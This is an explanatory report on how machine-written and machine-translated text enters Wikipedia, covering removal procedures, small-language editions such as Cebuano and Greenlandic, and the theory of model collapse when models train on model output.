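If our account's owner publishes anyway, an edit filter may log the change. Edit filters check each change against a set of conditions and can log or block changes that match. English Wikipedia has had one for possible machine-written text since December 5, 2025, and one for citations that may have come from a chatbot since September 16, 2026. A reviewer may also find the page by reading new articles, perhaps with a script that highlights links containing text some chatbots add.

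A reviewer who finds the canal article can mark it with a template, which warns readers and adds the page to a public list of suspected machine-written articles. Editors then check the citations. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* instructs them to remove any reference that doesn't exist, together with the content it supports, then replace or remove questionable sources and make sure that the remaining text accurately summarises the sources it cites. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing advises against fixing only the style, because removing the bold type and inflated phrases may leave the article just as wrong and harder to detect.

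The reviewer would also look through the account's other contributions, since a person who pastes in one generated article has often pasted in more. If there are many, the reviewer can open a case on the project's noticeboard, where volunteers divide up the checking. They try to find out when the person began using a model, and can usually skip anything written before ChatGPT's release.

### Removal without checking every claim

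Checking hundreds of edits one by one could take weeks. English Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content now lets editors remove them together. It applies if administrators have blocked the author for using AI, if the author has become inactive (no more than five edits to articles in 30 days), if the author admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up, or if editors reach a consensus at a noticeboard. If the author is blocked, editors must allow time for an appeal, usually about a week. The edits they remove must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely machine-written.

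If a case meets these conditions, editors can undo the person's changes to existing articles without reviewing each one. They can also propose a page for deletion if that person is its only significant contributor. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case and deletes the page unless someone has objected.

| Route | When editors can use it | Minimum wait | How another editor can save the text |
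|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion (G15) | The page has one of the three indicators | None | By showing that the page doesn't meet the criterion |
| Undoing edits presumptively | The author has a record of AI use | None once the conditions are met | By checking the text and sources, then restoring it |
| Proposed deletion of a page by such an author | The same, and nobody else contributed much | 5 days | By checking and correcting the page, then removing the notice |
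| Deletion discussion | Any page that someone thinks Wikipedia should not have | 7 days | By persuading the other participants |

Under this procedure, anyone may restore the text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it. The editors who cancelled Wiki Education's proposed deletions in 2025 didn't have to do this. Editors can also propose a page for this kind of deletion more than once, which the ordinary process doesn't allow.

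Editors will also remove some accurate text. If an author wrote part of an article by hand during the same weeks, editors may remove that part along with the rest, and they don't have to review it first. Whether it is restored depends on someone caring enough about the subject to read the sources.

Many articles don't need to be deleted. If the subject deserves an article, the clean-up guide calls for rewriting the page or cutting it down to a stub of a few reliable sentences. Volunteers turned TomWikiAssist's article "Long Bets" into a redirect, which sends readers to another page and leaves the old text in the revision history.

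### How long machine-written text survives

For training data, what matters is how much of this text is still in place when somebody copies the site. That depends on how quickly editors remove what they find and on how much they never find. If people post λ machine-written articles a day and each stays online for an average of *W* days, the number online at any time settles at

*N* = λ*W*

Suppose people post 30 machine-generated articles a day and editors find 27 of them. Under the presumptive procedure, a page whose author has been blocked may last about 12 days, with a week for an appeal and five days for the proposed deletion. If the articles editors found lasted 12 days on average, about 324 (27 × 12) would be awaiting removal on any given day. The three that editors miss each day have no such time limit, so their number would pass 324 in about 108 days and reach 1,095 after a year.

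In this example, halving the time to deletion would remove 162 articles from a dump, while halving the number of articles editors miss would remove nearly 550 after one year and twice as many after two. The paste warning and the filters could therefore improve training data more than faster deletion would, if they lead editors to text they would otherwise have missed.

The share of machine-generated text that editors miss is much harder to measure than the time to deletion. Wikipedia's public logs and its list of suspected articles include what editors have caught, but not text that nobody suspected. Wiki Education's audit gives limited evidence of such text, because some of the articles flagged in it dated from earlier terms and had been online for months at least.

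When editors collapse a chatbot-written comment on a talk page, they hide it from readers but leave it in the page's source, so it stays in the dump. The Common Pile's training data includes talk pages, so a program that only strips out the formatting could pass such a comment on to a model along with the human replies.

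## Machine translation and small-language Wikipedias

Editors can remove bad text only if someone who knows the language reads it. English Wikipedia has many thousands of such readers, while some editions have one or two. Small languages also tend to have little other text online, so developers who want a model to handle them rely on Wikipedia. Translation systems can learn from the same text, and people use those systems to write more articles. If this feedback loop is strong anywhere, it should be in these languages.

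### Articles from templates

In 2002, twenty years before ChatGPT came out, a bot called rambot added about 30,000 articles on American towns and counties to the English Wikipedia by putting census figures into ready-made sentences.

In 2007, Sérgio Meira borrowed the idea for the edition in Volapük, a language that a German priest invented in the nineteenth century. By an optimistic estimate, it has 200 speakers. Meira's bot wrote short articles, mostly about towns in France, Italy and the United States, and the edition grew from some 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 in November, overtaking the Arabic and Korean editions. Meira hoped the growth would attract people to the language. Critics proposed closing the edition in September and deleting the bot articles in December, but both proposals failed. Editors had deleted most of the bot articles by 2022, but nearly fifteen years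 of dumps contain them.

The largest bot-written Wikipedia edition is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and has about 6 million articles. Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, wrote most of them from databases of species and places. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on language models outside English, attributes most articles in the Cebuano, Swedish and Waray editions to Lsjbot.

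A person writes the sentences in a template, and a bot only fills in the blanks. If that person knows the language, thousands of articles will be grammatical, though nearly identical. A mistake in the template appears in every article, but a change to the bot can correct all of them. A translation system or language model composes each sentence separately, so its mistakes differ from page to page and someone has to find them one at a time.

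### What filters remove

The sameness of template text also makes it easy to filter out of training data. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran every edition except English through the kind of cleaning that developers normally reserve for web pages. One step removed articles that exactly matched another. The next looked for near-duplicates by estimating the Jaccard similarity of two articles:

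*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of short text sequences in the two articles. The filter treated two articles as duplicates if *J* was above 0.85. If two village stubs contain 100 sequences each and share 95 of them, *J* is 95/105, or 0.90, and the filter keeps only one. Two machine-translated articles about different subjects share few sequences, so both pass even if the translations are bad.

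The near-duplicate step removed 28% of all non-English articles but only 8% of the characters, because template articles are short. The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its articles, the Vietnamese 58% and the Swedish 47%. Cebuano must account for more than a quarter of the removed articles. The step tended to remove a larger share of articles from editions with a higher estimated share of bot-written articles (a correlation of 0.63).

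Machine translation is much harder to filter. Tatariya and colleagues also deleted characters that don't belong to a language's script, which exposed some of the worst failures. For example, the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one. But this step can't detect untranslated English in a language that uses the Latin alphabet, or bad sentences in the right script. The researchers see no easy way to detect translated text in small languages without human readers. Page records might help in some cases, and *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) explores this for the Egyptian Arabic edition.

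### Scots and Greenlandic

Scots Wikipedia shows that bad text written by a person can also survive for years. In August 2020, it came out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of its articles, about a third of the edition. They were largely English spelled to imitate a Scottish accent. A journalist had described the site in similar terms in 2014, but a review of the whole edition began only after the 2020 scandal. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and now has 34,000. Scots has well over a million speakers, but too few of them were reading and correcting the edition.

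People who didn't speak Greenlandic, a language with about 60,000 speakers, largely filled its Wikipedia using machine translation, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a September 2025 report in *MIT Technology Review*. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were wrong or unreadable, with grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims.

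On September 12, 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee, the volunteers who decide which language editions open and close, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the decision, which says that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades and that the edition had hardly grown in five years. The committee called most articles "short or unintelligible" but didn't estimate what share was machine-translated. It said the nonsense came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had been deleting this material without a community to help. The committee also cited an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland and the risk of harm to the language itself.

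Any remaining articles were to go to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers prepare new editions. The text also remains in older dumps.

Machine translation systems struggled with Greenlandic because a single word can combine many meaningful parts and express as much as an English sentence, and there is little text to learn from. Jones (2022), in *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data*, collected about 93,000 Greenlandic sentences from around 30 multilingual websites and tried to match them with Danish ones. A program then translated the Danish into English to create Greenlandic–English pairs. The resulting dataset was too small and noisy to improve an existing translation system.

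The Greenlandic case shows that machine-generated text entered a Wikipedia edition and stayed there, but not that the machine translators had been trained on that edition or that any later model got worse because of that text.

### Counts from other editions

No researcher has counted machine-translated articles in the same way across all editions. The available figures measure several different things.

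| Edition | What the share measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | Articles by bots | 99% | Tatariya and colleagues |
| Waray | Articles by bots | 90% | Tatariya and colleagues |
| Swedish | Articles by bots | 68% | Tatariya and colleagues |
| Yoruba | Exact copies of another article's text | nearly 60% | Tatariya and colleagues |
| Swahili | Signs of a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool | 41.5% | *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) |
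| Hindi | Signs of a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool | 15% | *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* |
| Vietnamese | Signs of a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool | 13% | *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* |

Many of the identical Yoruba pages contained only the word for "Reference". They make the edition look larger than it is, but a model can't learn much bad Yoruba from them.

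The last three rows come from a comparison of how different editions treat the same concepts. The researchers flagged an article if someone had started it in ContentTranslation, a tool that can supply a machine translation for an editor to correct. They also flagged it if its creator, or more than half of its recent editors, had a username ending in "bot". In Swahili, they flagged 44 of 106 articles. A flagged translation may still be good if a fluent editor corrected it. The check misses text translated on another website and pasted in.

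These articles aren't typical of their editions either. In Vietnamese, only 13% of them had signs of a bot or the translation tool, yet Tatariya and colleagues removed 58% of the whole edition as near-duplicates. Bots mostly write about subjects such as villages and species, while people are more likely to have written the articles on major concepts.

### Paid translators on English Wikipedia

Translation errors also reach English Wikipedia, where more people are available to catch them. In 2026, editors restricted translators working for the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to expand Wikipedia and uses language models for most of the work. According to 404 Media, an OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for full-time work. The expected output was 5 to 20 articles a week, which gives a full-time translator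 two to eight hours per article. OKA had published more than 1,500 articles.

Editors found that OKA had told its contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to paste articles into popular chatbots for translation. The instructions for one task, in a public spreadsheet, were to copy an article's introduction into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep only changes that made it more readable without altering its meaning. OKA had earlier recommended Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but switched after finding ChatGPT and Claude more accurate in its own comparison. It still recommended Grok to experienced editors for articles with many templates.

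Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup checked the first few translations on a list. Some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. A draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French noble family, cited a specific book page for the family's origins, but that page didn't mention the family. Lebleu avoided picking only the worst articles by checking them in order, but the sample was too small to estimate an error rate for all 1,500.

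Editors didn't ban OKA's work, and English Wikipedia still allows machine translation under separate guidance. But an OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for text that fails verification now faces a block if another example is found. Other editors may then presumptively delete that translator's contributions.

Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, acknowledged that errors occur but said OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He said that translators must check their text against the cited sources, that senior editors review samples, and that some of the worst cases came from individuals who had produced an unusually large number of articles for the hours they worked. OKA was also introducing a check in which a second language model compares the translation with the original. Zimmermann would have preferred rules that applied to everyone, not just OKA.

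The second model could catch a source that changed during translation by comparing the citation with the one in the original article. It can't detect claims that were already unsupported in the French article. A person still has to check the cited book for that, and two hours per article leaves little time to do it.

### How much of a language's text is Wikipedia

Wikipedia's share of the available text varies widely between languages, and for many of them the Bible supplies more. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection of web text in 1,868 language-script pairs. In 1,320 of these, more than half the documents came from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Most of that was Bible text, and Wikipedia's part was small in most languages. These figures cover crawled web pages, so Wikipedia's share would grow if a developer added a Wikipedia dump.

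Wikipedia makes up a very small part of the available Yiddish text. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 915 million Yiddish words built to train a model. Wikipedia supplied 2.77 million of them, or 0.3%, and more than 12,000 scanned books supplied most of the rest. Without the books, Wikipedia's share would be 1.4%, still far behind two discussion forums. But Yiddish has an unusually rich printed literature and an institution that had digitised it. Tatariya and colleagues count only 1,113 articles in the Cherokee Wikipedia and 187 in the Cree one, and describe Wikipedia as one of the few public sources of text in such languages.

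African languages have little text from either source. Of 341 active Wikipedia editions, 53 are in African languages, and together they hold less than 5% of all articles, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

Even a small share of Wikipedia text in a language's training data can matter if the rest is scripture. A model can learn grammar from a Bible translation, but not much about chemistry or modern government, so Wikipedia may supply most of the model's vocabulary for those subjects. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article regardless of quality.

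Bad articles can also affect which other pages enter the training data. CCNet, a widely used set of cleaning tools, sorts Common Crawl by language using a program trained on Wikipedia. If a Wikipedia edition consists largely of poor translations, such a program could learn to accept similar pages elsewhere on the web and reject some genuine ones.

### Machine translation across the web

The web already contained a great deal of machine translation before ChatGPT. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, searched Common Crawl data from December 2017 to February 2020 for sentences that appeared in several languages. They sorted 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into groups of translations.

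Sentences that existed in more languages had worse translations. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more, and the pattern held for all eight translation directions the researchers tested. They concluded that machines had produced most of the translations of sentences that existed in many languages. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

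The study's best-known figure, 57.1%, is the share of *translated* sentences that existed in three or more languages, not the share of the web that machines translated. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. The researchers couldn't calculate this share for the 36 languages with the least text, so their conclusion that machine translation makes up much of the web in small languages is a plausible inference. Their method may also have overcounted machine translations, because the program that matched sentences tended to rate them as closer to the original than human translations.

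Much of the text was poor before anyone translated it. Among English sentences that existed in eight or more languages, 40.1% were conversation or opinion, compared with 22.5% of those in only two. The researchers traced a sample of these mostly to low-effort articles, on deciding to be happy, for example, or with tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising revenue.

Katz and colleagues provide a newer and more direct count for Yiddish. They inspected web addresses and read sampled pages from the Yiddish part of mC4, a large web collection from before ChatGPT. At least 29.8% of the pages appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were Hebrew that a program had mislabeled as Yiddish. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources.

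### Looking for damage in the models

No study has shown that machine-translated text in a language's Wikipedia makes models worse at that language. Tatariya and colleagues came closest, training small models of about 10 million parameters on either the raw or the filtered Wikipedia edition in each of 50 languages and testing how well the models sorted texts by topic.

For most languages the difference was under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even where the filters had removed a lot of text. The Cebuano model improved by 12% after filtering. The Acehnese model got worse by about as much, probably because its edition had only 13,000 articles and lost more than half of them. When the team instead adapted XLM-R, a larger model that already knew many languages, filtering helped Acehnese too. A model may need even repetitive text if it hasn't already learned other languages.

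The Cebuano result is evidence that poor Wikipedia text can make a model worse. But the filters mainly removed templates and left most machine translation in place, and the models tested classify text rather than generate it. The team also tried further training with DeepSeek, which does generate text. Its error was low within the first few hundred steps, which suggested that it had already learned from Wikipedia, so the experiment couldn't show what the articles contributed.

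Katz and colleagues measured how often Yiddish text uses the language's many everyday words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin, which machine translations tend to replace with Germanic ones. These words made up 10.2% of the text on genuine Yiddish pages in mC4 but 3.6% on machine-translated pages. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B translated English sentences into Yiddish, 1.6% of its content words were of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, compared with 6.2% in native writers' versions.

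Llama's output may follow this pattern because it was trained on machine-translated pages. But it was also trained on far more German than Yiddish, and might favor Germanic words even if all its Yiddish training text were genuine. Further training on the new collection raised the rate to 4.7%, but the collection added much more Yiddish as well as better Yiddish. Training on the same amount of machine-translated text for comparison would separate the effects of quantity and quality. The evidence also concerns the web in general, and Wikipedia is a tiny part of the Yiddish text.

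Standard tests can miss this kind of damage. The automatic score that Katz and colleagues used for translation quality correlated only weakly (0.23) with whether a model used the right Hebrew-origin words, and some Yiddish benchmarks are themselves machine translations.

Machine-translated text can also be useful training material. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a deliberately translated collection covering 10 languages, including Swahili and Welsh. Its developers started from high-quality web pages and expected the important patterns of language to survive an imperfect translation. That is more plausible for languages with a competent translation system, which Greenlandic lacked when people began filling its Wikipedia edition.

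Scots would suit a more direct experiment. Researchers could train one model on the edition from before August 2020 and another on the edition from after the clean-up, keeping the amount of text and everything else the same. Scots speakers would then judge the models' output without knowing which model wrote it. Because a person wrote the bad Scots text, this experiment would measure the harm from a poor edition in general, not from machine translation in particular. A similar comparison using dumps of the Greenlandic edition would test machine translation itself, if enough readable text remains to train on.

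## What theory predicts when models train on model output

In recursive training, each model learns partly from the output of earlier ones. Theorists study this process with statistical models much simpler than a chatbot, which lets them calculate what happens after ten rounds or ten thousand. Some results predict a complete loss of variety and others only a small, permanent increase in error, depending largely on what happens to the original human data.

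*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) presents the pessimistic case and divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, models lose the tails of the original distribution, which for text means rare facts, words and phrasings. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

### Three sources of error

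Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up from one model to the next. A finite sample leaves some things out by chance. A model may also be unable to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will generate many values in the gap between them, where the data had almost none. Finally, training may miss the best version of the model that its design allows.

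More data reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the other two kinds of error. A more flexible model can represent the original data better, but it can also copy the random quirks of a particular sample more closely, so added flexibility may help or hurt.

The settings people use to generate text can distort it further. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that a low temperature removes rare material from generated text. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next word. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which leaves the alternative with 1.2%. Generating more text at that setting would not restore the alternative's original 10% share.

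### How a rare fact disappears

To isolate sampling error, Shumailov and colleagues consider a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose one statement in 1,000 concerns a particular village, and the model generates 1,000 statements for its successor to learn from. The chance that none of them mentions the village is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on those statements, it gives the village a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. This set-up, in which new synthetic data replaces the old data, is called replacement.

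If the village survives the first round, it may appear once or several times, and the next round starts from that new frequency. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Eventually a single statement fills the whole data set. Each statement's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency, so the village has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) similarly concludes that a simple statistical model of language always collapses if it trains on synthetic data alone.

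Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected number of rounds before total collapse grows with the amount of data. Given the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse in this simple setting.

Rare facts are much more likely to be lost. A fact that would appear once on average in the next data set has a 37% chance of being missed, whether that data set has a thousand statements or a quadrillion. For a fact expected ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly. They may fail to learn a fact that appears once in their training data, or infer a missing fact from related ones, so these probabilities illustrate the mechanism and don't predict which facts a chatbot will lose.

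### How variety shrinks

The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously, such as people's heights. Suppose someone draws 100 values from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them, and repeats the process with the new distribution. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does. With *n* values, the estimate averages (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance of the distribution they came from.

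With 100 values, each round therefore keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 rounds keep 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 values per round, 100 rounds would keep 90%.

Correcting this bias does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues use a corrected estimate, which divides by 99 instead of 100 and is right on average, and prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance. After 100 rounds, the median run keeps about 36% of its original variance. The average stays at 100% because the variance grows a great deal in a few runs.

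An average over many runs can differ from what usually happens in a single run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by its probability in a single sequence of models, because developers can't afford to train many sequences and average the results.

### Keeping the old data

In the other main set-up, accumulation, developers add each round's synthetic data to everything they already have. The original mention of the village then stays in the training data for good, but its share of the data can still shrink. If the first 1,000 synthetic statements omit the village, that share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

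Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two set-ups in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* input values. Each round supplies *T* examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects every answer. The error of the first model, trained on real data, is

*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

Under replacement, earlier work had shown that the error after *n* rounds is *nE*₁. Under accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that it is

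*Eₙ* = *E*₁ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

The squares come from averaging. Let *wₙ* be the weights of model *n*, and *zₙ* the error that the noise in batch *n* would cause in a model fitted to that batch alone. Model *n* − 1 generated the batch, so fitting a model to it alone would give *wₙ*₋₁ + *zₙ*. Under replacement, every new model is fitted this way, so each round adds another full-sized error. Because the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total error in model *n* has *n* times the variance of the first model's error.

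Under accumulation, the new batch is only one of *n*. The other *n* − 1 batches together give the previous model's weights, *wₙ*₋₁. In this set-up every batch has the same inputs, so fitting them all together simply averages the results:

*wₙ* = [(*n* − 1)*wₙ*₋₁ + (*wₙ*₋₁ + *zₙ*)] / *n* = *wₙ*₋₁ + *zₙ*/*n*

The new noise is reduced to 1/*n* of its full size. The test measures squared error, so the noise adds 1/*n*² as much error as it would under replacement.

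Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate this effect from that of keeping the old data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a third case, in which developers discard the old data each round but generate a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. Each round then adds 1/*n* instead of 1/*n*², and the sum grows without limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of *E*₁.

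| Round | Replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

By round 100 of accumulation, only 1% of the training data is real, but the error has grown by less than two-thirds. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider class of statistical models.

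The bound compares later models only with the first one. If people had supplied all the examples in the tenth round's data set, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of *E*₁, provided *T* is much larger than *d*. The accumulating model's error is about 15 times that. In this set-up, synthetic data does limited harm, but developers gain nothing from having ten times as much data.

### When more data stops helping

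Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much less comforting result, also for linear regression. They mix real examples with synthetic ones whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule. For a large data set of *n* examples, of which a share *p* is synthetic, the error in a simple case is approximately

*E* ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *c*² is the average squared difference between the answers that the right and wrong rules give. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The share is squared because the fitted rule is roughly a weighted average of the two, which puts it off by *p* times the difference between them.

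Suppose σ² and *c*² are both 1, *d* is 100, and 1% of the data is synthetic. The second term is then 0.0001. With 10,000 examples the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data adds only 1% to the error. With a million examples the two terms are equal. With 100 million, the first term drops to 0.000001, but the total error is still just over 0.0001, about 100 times what it would be with real data alone.

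Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a small share of synthetic data that can have this effect, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of 0.1% from their work. Neither figure is a threshold, because in the formula any fixed share eventually stops further data from helping. A smaller share does so later and at a lower level of error. Halving the share cuts the second term to a quarter of its size.

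Giving synthetic examples less weight in training also lowers this term, but eliminates it only if the weight goes to zero, and developers must first know which examples are synthetic. Using a larger model isn't a reliable remedy either, because poor synthetic data can harm large models more than small ones. The theory predicts that this may reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

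Both results can be true because they assume different kinds of error. In the chain of models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse, errors in the synthetic data come only from random noise in a finite sample, so larger batches make the data more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the error *c*² fixed however much data there is. They also study a single mixture of real and synthetic data rather than a chain of successive models.

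The kind of mistakes in chatbot text determines which result is the better guide to it. Random mistakes tend to average out, but if many chatbots attach claims to the wrong sources, or describe every village in the same inflated terms, adding more of their text won't correct the pattern.

### When accumulation fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, ask how far the reassuring result extends beyond linear regression. They study maximum likelihood for general families of distributions, with *n* new synthetic samples joining the data in each round. If the family is smooth, meaning that small changes in a model's parameters cause only small, regular changes in its output, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance between the parameters after *T* rounds and the true ones is at most

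*C* √(log(4*d*/δ) / *n*)

Here *d* is the number of parameters and *C* is a constant. The number of rounds, *T*, does not appear in the formula and matters only because *n* must grow at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of *T*. Accumulation can therefore keep a model accurate even as the share of real data approaches zero.

Without smoothness, a terrible model can follow a good first one. Barzilai and Shamir construct an example in which the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The possible models can also put a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a narrow spike anywhere in that range. The first fitted model puts almost no probability there, so it is an excellent approximation. But when it generates *n* new samples, the chance that at least one falls between 2 and 3 is about one in five.

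The second model is then trained on data that includes that stray value. In this family, the spike becomes much narrower and taller as its share of the probability grows. A tall spike on the stray value raises the likelihood so much that the maximum-likelihood fit moves a substantial share of the probability there. This one generated data point ruins the model, even though the training set still contains all the real data.

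This example needs a different family for each sample size. In another, a single family fails at every sample size, after a number of rounds that can be made to grow arbitrarily slowly with sample size. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and think such failures are unlikely without the extreme sensitivity built into them. They think neural networks mostly satisfy the smoothness conditions, at least approximately. Their positive theorem also assumes that the family contains the true distribution, so it doesn't cover models that can't represent the data.

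A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose each model shifts its answers by the same amount *b* from the average of its training data, always in the same direction. Under replacement, the shift after *n* rounds is *nb*. Under accumulation, it is

*b* (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The drift comes to 2.9*b* after ten rounds and 5.2*b* after 100. Keeping the old data slows it a great deal, but it has no upper limit unless new human data also arrives or someone corrects the errors.

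### Fresh data and networks of models

Two papers from 2026 examine what outside information does to the loop. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. In each round, a share α of the training data is fresh and real, and the rest comes from the latest model. When the errors in each round are small, the contribution of an error made *m* rounds ago to the divergence from the real data shrinks by a factor of

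(1 − α)²ᵐ

With 10% fresh data, about 12% of an old error's contribution remains after ten rounds, and with 50%, about a millionth remains. But if every new model introduces an error above some minimum size, the total error can never fall to zero. The theorem is about diffusion models, and most chatbots work differently, but the general pattern agrees with results for other kinds of model.

Most of this theory covers one model learning from its own output, but text on the web comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models and data sources as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one learns from another. A source is stable if it doesn't change from round to round, as with human data or an old model that nobody retrains.

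Under the theorem's conditions, a group of models collapses if its members learn only from themselves or one another. Any model that learns from the group, directly or through other models, also collapses. In one example, three models train on each other's output, and a fourth trains on a mixture of human data and output from one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if most of its training data is human.

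Conversely, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all of that data traces back to stable sources, as when it learns only from a good teacher model. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, assuming that each source a model draws on supplies at least a fixed share of its training data in every round and that the rounds continue forever.

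In this framework, general-purpose language models would normally avoid collapse because their developers train them on large archives of human text. A small translation system would be at greater risk if its developers kept retraining it on its own output without adding human text.

A third paper, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), studies programs that first choose which variables look relevant and then fit a model to those alone. If model-generated answers replace real ones, the program can drop a variable that matters, and later fitting cannot recover it. Zhang and Chen tested three selection methods on a data set with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. With all three, the choice of variables moved away from the one that real answers would have given, and models fitted to the chosen variables became less accurate, even when fitted with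 real answers.

Accumulating data prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. A larger sample makes the estimated ranking more precise but can't correct a wrong one.

Developers make a similar early decision when they filter web pages for training. If a filter like Olmo 3's, which learned largely from chatbot answers, rejects unusual human writing, the language model never sees that writing. This is only an analogy, because Zhang and Chen's theorem is about variables, not documents. Biased selection of samples is closer to what a filter does, and they also cite a 2026 result that it can speed up collapse.

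### What counts as collapse

Researchers define model collapse differently, so they can agree on the calculations and still disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Three are based on average error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase, or growth without limit. Four are based on the range of the output: variety falls towards zero, distinct groups vanish or merge, rare data disappears, or the model produces data unlike anything in the original. In the eighth, additional data no longer improves the model at the usual rate.

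Researchers disagreed about whether one image generator had collapsed. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing, so they interpreted the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

The normal distribution shows how much can depend on the definition of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues measure the distance between the original distribution and the fitted one, and prove that its expected value grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that this growth comes from the mean drifting a little further each round, not from the loss of variance or of the tails. With 100 samples a round and the corrected variance estimate, the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the original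 mean equals the original variance after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

With maximum likelihood, the spread shrinks fast enough to keep the mean from drifting without limit. Each step is smaller on average than the last, and the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point never exceeds the original variance, however many rounds there are. Dividing by 100 instead of 99 when estimating the variance therefore prevents collapse in the sense of unlimited error, but it makes the loss of variety worse.

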